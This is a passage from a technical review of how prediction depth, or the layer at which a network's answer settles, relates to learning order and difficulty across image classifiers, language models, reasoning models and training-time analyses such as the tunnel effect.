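The layer at which an image settles does not always match how difficult people find it. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) measured prediction depth in a VGG16 on CIFAR-10H, which adds 51 human labels to each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Some images settled only in late layers, even though people classified them easily and most of their nearest neighbors in pixel space had the same label. Many of these images had cluttered backgrounds or contained text. In some airplane pictures,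 the network seemed to treat the contrail as a bird's neck or leg. In contrast, a truck with no visible cabin settled very early as a ship. Meng and colleagues picked out these cases with an interactive tool, so the examples illustrate possible mismatches but don't show how common each one is.

### Needed computation or small margins

Baldock and colleagues measured depth only after training, so none of these results shows that any image's settling layer moved during training. Measuring 250 models doesn't change this, because none of them was an earlier checkpoint.

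The link between learning order and depth in the finished network also has more than one explanation. Baldock and colleagues favor what they call a computational view, in which a network effectively makes its prediction for an easy image within a few layers and uses more layers for a difficult one. They believe their results come from the layered structure of the features, with each layer building on the one below. A network might learn simple features first, and the images that need only those features would then be learned earlier in training and settle in earlier layers.

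Some evidence for this view doesn't depend on probes. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), a theoretical paper on how deep networks learn layered features, says that a network with one hidden layer can classify around 70 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly from rough colors and patterns. It says the last 1 percent of accuracy requires details that only very deep networks can detect, such as whether an animal's face has a beak. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes 2019 experiments by Mangalam and Prabhu in which deep networks first learned the examples that non-deep methods also classify correctly. If that is right, the examples learned early need less depth, at least in the sense that a shallower method can classify them.

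The other explanation is based on margins. Prediction depth and iteration learned both measure when the last disagreement with the same final answer occurs, prediction depth across layers and iteration learned across training steps. If the final answer has only a small margin over another class, a readout from any other layer or training step has a good chance of giving that other class. The last disagreement is then likely to come late both in the network and in training.

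A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each earlier readout of a toss-up image independently disagrees with the final answer half the time. The chance that at least one of the three readouts before the final one disagrees is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. For a clear image whose readouts disagree 5 percent of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The same calculation applies to both layers and training steps, so the toss-up image tends to settle late and be learned late, even though it needs no more computation than the clear one. The effect remains even though real readouts are not independent and become more reliable toward the output.

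Small margins would also explain why separately trained models disagree about late-settling images, since a small difference in the random initialization is enough to push such an image across the boundary. The results of Kwok and colleagues also fit this account. One of their ten scores was the area under the margin, which is the average lead of the true class over its nearest rival during training, and it had almost the same weight in the common component as iteration learned. However, the two scores overlap partly by construction, because an image learned early has a positive margin for more of the training run, which raises its average.

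The four kinds of difficulty suggest that each explanation is right about some images. Small margins better explain why held-out ostriches settle late. A shortage of computation can't be the reason, because in the most extreme cases of this type a probe could nearly always read the right class at layer 4, before later layers overrode it. The pictures in the "ambiguous" row fit the computational view better, since their classes become recognizable only in later layers.

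One could try to separate the explanations statistically, by testing whether depth and iteration learned still correlate among images with the same margin. The standard tool is the partial correlation,

r(D, I given M) = [r(D, I) − r(D, M) · r(I, M)] / √{[1 − r(D, M)²] · [1 − r(I, M)²]},

where D is depth, I is iteration learned and M is the logarithm of the output margin. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, r(D, I) is 0.70 and r(D, M) is −0.70. Baldock and colleagues don't report r(I, M), the correlation between iteration learned and margin. If it were −0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and if it were −0.9, it would be 0.22. It would fall to zero only as r(I, M) approached −1. The two published coefficients come from different sets of images and models, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the measured margin would probably not account for the whole correlation.

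Even a properly measured partial correlation wouldn't decide between the two explanations. The margin in the finished network is an imperfect measure of how close an image was to the boundary throughout training, so some correlation could remain even if boundaries fully explained it. And if no correlation remained, the computational view could still be right, because an image that needs more layers than the network has might end up with a small margin as a result.

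A better test would compare each image with itself across the 250 models, which contain many records of the same image, each with its own depth and iteration learned. If an image settles deeper than usual in the runs that learn it later than usual, stable differences between images can't be the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues found this kind of link within runs for some pairs of scores, such as iteration learned and the number of forgetting events. But an image's margin also varies from run to run, so the test would need to account for that too.

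The most direct test of whether needed computation explains learning order would measure the computation an image needs without using a probe. Baldock and colleagues considered defining depth by training networks of different depths without the image, then finding how many layers it takes to classify it correctly. They note that this would take a lot of computation, and that the harder of two images for a shallower network can be the easier one for a deeper network. If the explanation is right, the number of layers an image requires should predict when a large network learns it, even among images with similar margins.

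### Later work and larger networks

The 2021 experiments are small by current standards, with networks of at most 18 layers and tiny images. The VGG16 models reached 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with about 90 percent for the VGG16 that Meng and colleagues trained. Baldock and colleagues expected the same results in larger models, on larger datasets and in tasks other than image classification, but left testing this to later work.

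The later image studies described here do not compare iteration learned with prediction depth, because Kwok and colleagues measured only the former and Meng and colleagues measured only the latter. Meng and colleagues also compressed the hidden states and used an approximate neighbor search to save time, so their depths are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

None of these depth measurements come from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with the kind of layers used in language models. A vision transformer holds a separate vector for each patch, so a researcher would first have to choose which vectors the probe compares. The coefficients of 0.70 to 0.83 come from VGG16, and there is no strong reason to assume the same values for a network built so differently.

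## Learning order and settling layer in trained language models

Belrose and colleagues ran a language-model version of the image experiments, partly to check that their new lens gave sensible depths. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from eleven benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. (They write "twelve" in the text of their paper but list eleven in the results table.) They computed the iteration learned from the model's top answers at all 143 checkpoints.

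The researchers applied the tuned lens only to the last checkpoint, so the correlations below can't show whether any question's settling layer moved during training.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Rank correlation, tuned lens | Rank correlation, logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | everyday physical common sense | 2 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 2 | 0.585 | −0.340 | F1 score of 0.381 |
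| ARC-Easy | school science | usually 4 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 2 | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | usually 4 | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
| SciQ | science exam questions | 4 | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| WinoGrande | which of two nouns fills a gap | 2 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 4 | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
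| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 2 | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 3 | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 2 | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, questions whose answers became fixed early in training tend to settle in earlier layers of the finished model. The rank correlation is positive on every benchmark and averages 0.49, so learning order accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the order of settling layers. The link looks weaker than the 0.70 to 0.83 that Baldock and colleagues found with VGG16, although those were Pearson coefficients.

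Some of the weakness may come from the time scale, since the checkpoints are evenly spaced at intervals of about 0.7 percent of training. All answers that became fixed before the first checkpoint get the same iteration learned, and a change that reverses between two checkpoints is not recorded.

The logit lens gave a lower correlation on 8 of the 11 benchmarks, with an average of 0.32. On QQP the correlation changed from 0.585 to −0.340, even though the model, the questions and the iterations at which they were learned were the same. With only the logit lens, a researcher would have concluded that the QQP questions learned early settle in later layers.

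Belrose and colleagues treat the higher correlations as evidence in favor of the tuned lens. This is reasonable if one already assumes that learning order and depth are related, but then the correlations can't also be independent evidence of that relationship. The tuned lens's lower bias and the causal tests are better reasons to trust it.

### Fixed answers and correct answers

Pythia 12B scored 21.4 percent on LogiQA and 32.4 percent on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing would score about 25 percent, and 53.0 percent on QNLI, where it would score about 50 percent. Iteration learned doesn't require a correct answer, so many of the answers that counted as learned on these benchmarks were wrong. The correlation of 0.498 on LogiQA therefore can't describe the order in which the model learned to answer the questions correctly, because its accuracy there was no better than chance.

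A model that can't do a task might still show the correlation because it has a default answer. Suppose a model's default is "yes" from early in training, and the middle layers of the finished model also default to "yes" until later layers change some answers to "no". Questions that end up with "yes" will then have a low iteration learned and a shallow depth, while questions that end up with "no" will be high on both measures. This produces a positive correlation even if the "no" questions are no harder.

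Default answers of this sort occur inside trained models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied tuned lenses to four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. When Pythia-6.9B was asked whether a review was positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead, on average, until the last layer. On MMLU, a broad exam with options A to D, the model's top choice kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

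Gupta and colleagues describe two stages. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rise to the top of the lens's ranking, and the later layers then choose among them. To test this without a lens, they took the hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was past the transition between stages. Prediction depth on a multiple-choice benchmark therefore mostly measures how long the second stage lasts.

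A default answer is a less likely explanation on PiQA and ARC-Easy, where each question has its own answer choices. These benchmarks have two of the three highest correlations in the table. For yes-or-no benchmarks, one could compute the correlation separately among questions with the same final answer. If it disappeared in both groups, the default would explain it. Belrose and colleagues give one coefficient per benchmark, which combines the groups.

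### Which words settle early

When language models predict ordinary text, the depth at which they settle on a word varies a good deal by part of speech. Gupta and colleagues gave each model the openings of Wikipedia passages, cut off at random points, and sorted the predicted words by part of speech, using 100,000 openings per category. They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

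A word can reach the top rank and then lose it, as "star" did in the nursery rhyme, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement using the last time a word reached that rank. They found the same ordering.

They also measured how often the lens's top word at a given layer matched the model's final prediction. At layer 10, the two matched almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. These are averages over large categories, so some nouns may still settle in the earliest layers.

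*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives examples from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11. After "Abraham," "Lincoln" is already the top prediction at layer 0. In a sentence about astronauts, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10, and in a phrase about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11. "Lincoln" is easy to predict from the single word before it, even though it isn't a common word.

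Balogh also ran the tuned lens over 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text and recorded the first layer at which the lens predicted the actual next token.

| Where the true next token first reached the top | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Before any layer, or at layer 0 | 9.7% |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 5.3% |
| Layers 5 and 6 | 7.4% |
| Layers 7 to 9 | 17.8% |
| Layers 10 and 11 | 6.7% |
| Never | 53.0% |

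He calls this first match "lock-in," although later layers can still change the prediction. The shares in the table imply that the lens found the true token at some layer for 47 percent of the tokens, whereas the model's final output was right for only 39 percent. Later layers therefore replaced the right answer for about 8 percent of the tokens. The table also omits the settling layers of wrong predictions, which made up most of the model's output.

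### The first word of a fact

Gupta and colleagues also measured depth within factual answers of one, two or three tokens, such as "New York City" for the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in." They kept only the answers that the model got right, and again recorded the first layer at which each token became the top-ranked prediction.

In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. One-token answers became top-ranked at about layer 15 in this model and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both. Measurements based on the last crossing gave a similar pattern.

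The drop from layer 27 to layer 12 probably occurs because the model has to find the fact to predict "New", while "York" and "City" follow from the preceding words. But the three averages come from different sets of facts. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues used 409 prompts at the first position, 846 at the second and 924 at the third. Some of the drop could therefore come from the difference in facts, and averaging over only the facts present at all three positions would remove this effect.

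The pattern also partly depends on whether the model answers correctly. Gupta and colleagues separately examined wrong answers that still stated a fact, using another language model to mark where each answer ended. Later tokens still tended to need fewer layers than the first, but the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. They suggest that producing the start of a wrong fact may take less effort.

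### Settling depth in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used settling depth to estimate how much work goes into each token of such a chain. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at three levels of reasoning effort, along with DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

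They read each layer with the logit lens and compared its whole distribution with the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions. A token's depth is

c = the smallest l such that JSD(final distribution, distribution at layer l) ≤ 0.5.

A token counts as "deep-thinking" if c falls in about the last 15 percent of layers, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B.

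Chen and colleagues describe this as a strict notion of settling, but it only requires the divergence to fall below the threshold once. If a token's divergences over six layers are 0.65, 0.45, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0, the formula gives a depth of 2, although the divergence rises above the threshold again at layer 3 and stays below it only from layer 5. Their depths are therefore lower limits on a settling layer defined with the same threshold.

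In an answer by GPT-OSS-120B to a graduate-level science question, words such as "and" and "is" converged at shallow layers, as did the standard phrases around the final answer. The tokens after operators such as "+" or "=" converged at deeper layers, as did the answer itself. This is only one example, but it agrees with the averages for function and content words in the smaller models that Gupta and colleagues studied.

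Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question in three mathematics competitions and a science benchmark, then sorted the responses into five bins by their share of deep-thinking tokens. In their main result, the correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69 across eight model settings and the four benchmarks. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.59.

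Late settling went with more errors in the image studies, but those studies measured the depth at which one answer settled, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the mix of tokens in a long text. A response padded with stock phrases will have a low share of deep tokens even if the question is hard. The correlations also vary around their averages. Each is calculated from five points, and although 30 of the 32 are positive, the one for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition is −0.66.

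Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, instead looked for the layer where the top token last changed, applying the logit lens to six open models as they responded to nine prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only model with no training after pretraining, 33 percent of tokens settled in the final quarter of the layers. More than half did in each of the other five models, with a high of 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B.

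One of those five is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained further on the reasoning of a larger model. Its settling layer was deeper than the original model's, but the further training may not be the cause, because Hu measured each model on text it had generated itself. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the original Llama fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, while the further-trained version used 311. Tokens that continue a loop are easy to predict, so the original model may have settled at a shallower layer because its text was easier. Running both models on the same text would remove that difference.

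### Noisy images and misleading prompts

A lower-quality input makes the provisional answer less stable from layer to layer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, three models that take both images and text. They asked each model whether an object was in a photograph and used a tuned lens to follow the probability of "yes" through the layers. The answer fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it converged. The number of flips between "yes" and "no" rose steadily as the researchers added random noise, glass blur or motion blur. In clean photographs, the answer flipped more often for less prominent objects.

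The low-margin explanation from the image studies would predict this, since noise brings the two answers closer together. But the number of flips doesn't determine the settling layer, since an answer can flip four times and settle at layer 10, or flip only once, at layer 30. Fedzechkina and colleagues also trained their lenses only on text, so some of the fluctuation could come from applying the lenses to hidden states unlike those they were fitted to.

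Misleading prompts can instead cause later layers to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment by Halawi and colleagues, giving three small open models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. The lens's accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the output. On such prompts, the model settles late on a wrong answer after having, in some sense, passed through the right one, much as happened with the held-out ostriches.

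### What token frequency could explain

Token frequency could explain a link between learning order and depth. Early in training, a language model can reduce its error a lot by learning how often each token occurs, before it can make much use of context. The lowest layers of the finished model have also gathered little context, so a common token is the best guess there too. Predictions of "the" would then be learned early in training and settle in early layers, even if training steps and layers had no other connection.

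Gupta and colleagues give strong evidence for the part of this explanation about depth. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of ordinary text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these tokens accounted for more than 75 percent of the tuned lens's top guesses, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced nearly 80 percent of those early guesses.

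At the first layer, the lens returns a common word such as "the" for most inputs, and sometimes that word is correct. Such a match usually doesn't show that the layer has identified the next word. For such words, a shallow settling layer reflects the default guess more than how quickly the model processed the sentence.

The lens itself might have produced the common guesses, since its training rewards it most for getting common tokens right. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training a new lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. A lens that ignored the hidden state would then have been unlikely to predict "the," but "the" was still the second most common guess in the early layers. This suggests that the word's prominence comes from the hidden states. With the logit lens, however, rare tokens dominated the early guesses, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that lens's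 failure to decode early layers. A study using the logit lens could therefore miss the early settling of common words.

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect on a correlation could be. Take equal numbers of common and rare tokens, and suppose that depth and iteration learned are unrelated within each group. If the averages of the two groups are two standard deviations apart on both measures, the variance between groups equals the variance within them, and the correlation over all the tokens is

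r = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

That is about the average in the Pythia table. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, and the table covers answers to questions rather than running text, but the example shows that a correlation of this size can arise without any link among equally common tokens.

Frequency can't fully explain depth, because the same word can settle at different layers. In the science answer from GPT-OSS-120B, the token "13" appeared in earlier and earlier layers after its first use, though its frequency in the training data hadn't changed. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, varied the position of the relevant document among several that a model had to read before answering a question. With the document in the middle, the right answer first appeared at about the same layer as usual but took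 many more layers to become final, even though moving a document doesn't change how common the answer is. The study is small and reports averages from a logit lens, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the "13" and "Lincoln" examples. Depth seems to depend on how easily a word can be predicted from the nearby text as well as on how common the word is.

Frequency may explain why early-learned predictions tend to settle in early layers. It is a confound only for the stronger claims that learning a prediction early causes it to settle early, or that both measures reflect the amount of computation a prediction needs.

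Testing that stronger claim requires controlling for frequency and measuring learning order in the same experiment. Gupta and colleagues used their reweighted lens to check for bias in the readout but didn't use it to study learning order, and Belrose and colleagues measured learning order without separating the answers by how common they were. A direct test could take thousands of places in a text where a fully trained Pythia model predicts "the" and correlate depth with iteration learned across only those places. The places would also need to be matched on how strongly the preceding word predicts "the," because a preceding word can make the next one easy to predict, as "Abraham" does for "Lincoln." Any correlation that remained after this matching would have to come from something other than the frequency of the word or the word pair.

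## Image classifiers measured epoch by epoch

Researchers have to examine a network's layers more than once during training to find out whether settling layers move. Several groups have done this with image classifiers, usually after each epoch (one full pass through the training set). Most measured how well each layer separates the classes across a whole dataset. Of the studies below, only the one on chest X-rays measured prediction depth.

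### Prediction depth in a chest X-ray classifier

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They wanted an early warning that a network relies on misleading features, such as the chest drains used to treat the condition. They expected the early layers to pick up such features early in training, so they recomputed the images' prediction depths and plotted a histogram at each stage of training.

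Baldock and colleagues had designed prediction depth for fully trained networks. To use it on networks still in training, Murali and colleagues added a rule for images whose answer is still unclear. Each probe takes a vote among the image's 29 nearest neighbors, and the vote is invalid if the share for a class is within 0.1 of one half. A class therefore needs at least 18 votes for the result to be valid. If any of the last three probes falls short, the image has no defined depth at that epoch. An X-ray with 24, 20 and 17 votes for "pneumothorax" at the last three probes would have an undefined depth, even though "pneumothorax" won all three votes.

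The histogram for the first epoch already had prominent peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88, along with a group of undefined images. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 kept nearly the same height throughout training. As the undefined group shrank, the peak at layer 88 grew in proportion.

Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers need more time to converge, so the images that depend on those layers are undefined at first. The result gives some support to the link between learning order and depth, because images with shallow depths had clear votes by the end of the first epoch, while many deep ones had them only later. But the first epoch already had a peak at layer 88, so the match is incomplete. The epoch at which an image gets a defined depth can also differ from its iteration learned, since a vote can rise from 17 to 18 without changing the answer.

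A histogram gives the number of images at each depth but not which images they are, so a steady peak may not contain the same images throughout training. Suppose that after the first epoch, 60 of 100 X-rays settle at layer 4 and the other 40 are undefined. At the end of training, 60 settle at layer 4 and 40 at layer 88. The original 60 may have stayed at layer 4 while the other 40 came to settle at layer 88. Or the 40 undefined X-rays may have come to settle at layer 4 while 40 of the original 60 moved to layer 88.

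| Change between the first epoch and the last | Images, steady history | Images, swapping history |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, stays at layer 4 | 60 | 20 |
| Layer 4, moves to layer 88 | 0 | 40 |
| Undefined, settles at layer 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Undefined, settles at layer 88 | 40 | 0 |

In the swapping history, 40 images moved 84 layers deeper and 40 others took their places. The totals are compatible with any number of such swaps from 0 to 40. All 40 would be far-fetched, but a few would not be surprising.

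The histograms also don't show which answer the probes agreed on for each image. Murali and colleagues look for the layer from which all the probes agree at a given epoch, without comparing them with the network's output or the true label. If the probes for an X-ray agreed on "healthy" from layer 4 onward after the first epoch, and on "pneumothorax" from layer 4 onward after the tenth, the X-ray would stay in the same bar.

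The epoch-by-epoch histograms come from a single network. Murali and colleagues repeated some of their other experiments, on simpler images, and the finished networks' histograms were consistent across four runs. They also saw a tall early peak after two epochs on other datasets with misleading features. Neither check shows whether the steady peaks at layers 4 and 40 would recur in a second X-ray network.

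### An average that rises although no image moves

The steady history is a clear case of a composition effect. After the first epoch, only 60 of the 100 X-rays have a defined depth, and all of them settle at layer 4, so the average depth is 4. By the end, the 40 undefined images have settled at layer 88, and the average is

(60 × 4 + 40 × 88) / 100 = 37.6.

The average has risen by more than 33 layers, although every image that had settled stayed at layer 4.

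The result depends entirely on how a researcher counts the undefined images at the start.

| Treatment of the 40 undefined images | Average after the first epoch | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4 | 37.6 |
| Counted at layer 88 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Counted at layer 121, the last layer | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The average for the same 100 images can thus rise, stay level or fall, and all three results are calculated correctly. A paper that reported only the average could support a different account of training with each one.

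Like this example, the actual X-ray histograms have steady early peaks and a growing late one. This pattern would make the average depth over the defined images rise, so the rise would not be evidence that the network had started to use more layers on images it could already classify.

Keeping the set of images fixed removes the effect here too. Only the 60 images at layer 4 have a defined depth at both epochs, and their average depth doesn't change. The other 40 have no defined depth at the earlier epoch.

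### Class centers over 500 epochs

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks with different numbers of layers on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. For each layer, they plotted the share of images that lay closer to the center of their own class than to that of any other class. Unlike prediction depth, this measure always uses the true label.

In networks with at least eight hidden layers, nearly all the training images ended up closest to their own class center from the eighth layer upward. Galanti and colleagues report an effective depth of 7 for these networks. Their formal definition would give 8 if the eighth layer is the first to qualify, so they may be counting from zero in the text. Deeper networks had more layers above this point but about the same effective depth.

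The exact effective depth depends on what share of the training images is allowed to lie closer to another class's center than to their own. With a tolerance of 2 percent, Galanti and colleagues report an effective depth of 5 for a ten-layer network of the same kind.

Galanti and colleagues compare trained networks of different sizes and show that effective depth ends low. They calculate it only for the end of training, using either the last epoch or an average over the last 20, with five random starts. They plot the accuracy of each layer throughout training but don't report that effective depth falls, although the "bias towards depth minimization" in the paper's title could suggest a gradual decline.

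They do observe that the top layers become separable at about the same epoch, which suggests that effective depth would drop in a jump instead of layer by layer. In a hypothetical 16-layer network with a tolerance of 5 percent, suppose the class-center error at epoch 60 is 6 percent at layers 8 to 16 and higher at earlier layers. No layer is within the tolerance, so the effective depth is 16 by definition. If the error at layers 8 to 16 falls to 4 percent a few epochs later, the effective depth drops to 8, although the change could involve as few as 2 percent of the images.

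The training schedule might help explain the timing. Galanti and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, to a tenth of its value at epochs 60, 120 and 160. Such cuts often reduce training error abruptly, and they affect all layers at once, so a single cut could move several layers past the threshold together. Training the same networks with a constant learning rate would test this.

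Effective depth also can't register what happens at a layer after it qualifies. Galanti and colleagues therefore plotted a second measure, which compares the spread within two classes with the distance between their centers:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

Here Var₁ and Var₂ are the average squared distances of the hidden states from their class centers, μ₁ and μ₂. Suppose the points of two classes lie on circles of radius 1 with centers 2 apart. Each point is closest to its own center, except where the circles touch, but V is still (1 + 1) / (2 · 4) = 0.25. Further training could tighten the clusters and bring V close to zero without changing the effective depth.

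### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar split between useful and nearly redundant layers. The lower layers, called the extractor, build hidden states in which a linear probe can separate the classes. The upper layers, called the tunnel, compress these hidden states and add little accuracy. The tunnel begins at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95 or 98 percent of the finished network's accuracy.

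| Network | Dataset | Start of tunnel, 95% threshold | Start of tunnel, 98% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

(CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from another dataset.) In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary nine layers deeper, because accuracy is almost flat over those layers. Even at the same 95 percent threshold, another experiment in the paper puts the boundary for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 at layer 31 instead of 29. A shift of one or two layers during training would be hard to distinguish from such variation.

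In MLPs of different sizes, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so adding layers only made it longer. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, which performed about as well as the full network unless they were shorter than its extractor. This suggests, without relying on a probe, that the length of the extractor is close to the depth the task needs. However, this result applies to the dataset as a whole, and some images might need far fewer layers.

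To see when the split between extractor and tunnel appears, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs. They used linear probes for the finished network, but here they judged the split by how much each layer's weights changed from one checkpoint to the next. The weights changed much less in the tunnel than in the extractor. This difference was visible early in training, and the length of the tunnel then stayed roughly constant.

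They also measured the numerical rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It is computed by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest one. During the first 75 training steps of 128 images each, about a fifth of the first epoch, the rank in the deeper layers collapsed to near the number of classes and stayed there until training ended. Over the following epochs, the rank tended to rise in the early layers and fall in the deeper ones, with the switch from rising to falling close to the start of the tunnel.

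By both measures, the split appears very early in training and then stays at about the same depth. But neither measure identifies the layer at which the network's answer stops changing. A network that maps every image to nearly the same vector has hidden states of very low rank, yet it hasn't separated any classes. A low rank after 75 steps therefore doesn't mean that a probe at layer 7 could already match the network's output. Masarczyk and colleagues say it is not yet understood whether low rank and changes in the weights coincide with the classes becoming separable.

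Small weight changes are just as hard to interpret. The tunnel's weights changed little during training, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial values, the network's performance fell sharply.

In a further experiment, they trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. The tunnels were interchangeable. With the first extractor, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0 percent using the original tunnel and 92.5 percent using the later one. The extractors were not interchangeable, since the later extractor with its own tunnel reduced accuracy on those classes to 50.8 percent. So the tunnel can keep working while the layers below it learn new classes. This depended on the two tasks having the same number of classes. When the network learned three classes and then seven, restoring even the uppermost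 layers from the first stage reduced accuracy on the second task.

These experiments make it unlikely that the whole boundary moved far during ordinary training. A firmer answer would require linear probes at each checkpoint. It would also require a choice of threshold, because 95 percent of the finished network's accuracy is much harder for an early checkpoint to reach than 95 percent of its own accuracy.

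### Accuracy at each layer during training

Before either of these studies, Alain and Bengio compared the layers of their small digit classifier at the start and end of training. In the untrained network, the error fell most at the first ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After training, the error fell at nearly every step through the network. These two measurements don't show how the pattern changed during training.

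Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, took measurements after every epoch for 100 epochs. Most of their experiments used two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, and covered eight kinds of network, including an MLP, a VGG network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. For the larger networks, each measurement used 500 randomly chosen images.

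Their measure starts from the differences between the hidden states of airplanes and those of automobiles. It projects each difference onto a line, which gives one number dᵢⱼ for each pair of images, and then calculates

separability = |Σ dᵢⱼ| / Σ |dᵢⱼ|.

If the projected differences for four pairs are 3, 2, 1 and −1, the separability is 5/7, or about 0.71. The value is 1 if a flat boundary perpendicular to the line can separate the classes, and close to 0 if they overlap heavily. Ideally, the line would be the one that gives the highest value, but Zhang and colleagues used the line through the two class averages to save time.

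As training accuracy increased, the classes became more separable at every layer or block measured. Dips in accuracy tended to occur near dips in separability. Layers closer to the output separated the classes better.

Every layer improves at separating the classes, but settling layers can still become either shallower or deeper. The invented accuracies below illustrate this, with accuracy rising at every layer.

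| Checkpoint | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 (output) | First layer above 65% | First layer with 95% of the output's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 55% | 67% | 69% | 70% | 6 | 6 |
| Finished | 66% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 3 | 9 |

The boundary moves from layer 6 to layer 3 with a fixed target of 65 percent, but from layer 6 to layer 9 with a target relative to the checkpoint's own output. The two results differ because the lower layers have improved, but the upper layers have improved more. A fixed target measures how early the network reaches a given standard, while a relative target measures how much the remaining layers still add. Defining the settling layer by a checkpoint's own output is closer to using a relative target.

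Newer studies report that linear classifiers at the early layers of vision transformers can become less accurate as training continues. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) tracks their accuracy at several depths over the training epochs. In EffVit, accuracy kept increasing at the later depths, while at the early depths it rose at first and then gradually declined.

*Hypernym Bias* (2025) found something similar in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Linear probes on its initial layers were more accurate early in training than at the end, both for specific classes and for the broader categories that contain them. The paper's explanation is that training removes excess information from the classification token, the vector the model uses to compute its final answer.

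These results differ from the steady rise that Zhang and colleagues found in every network, including a vision transformer. Telling airplanes from automobiles is far easier than the usual tasks for ViT-B/16, and the studies also used different measures. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a general rule about early layers would be premature.

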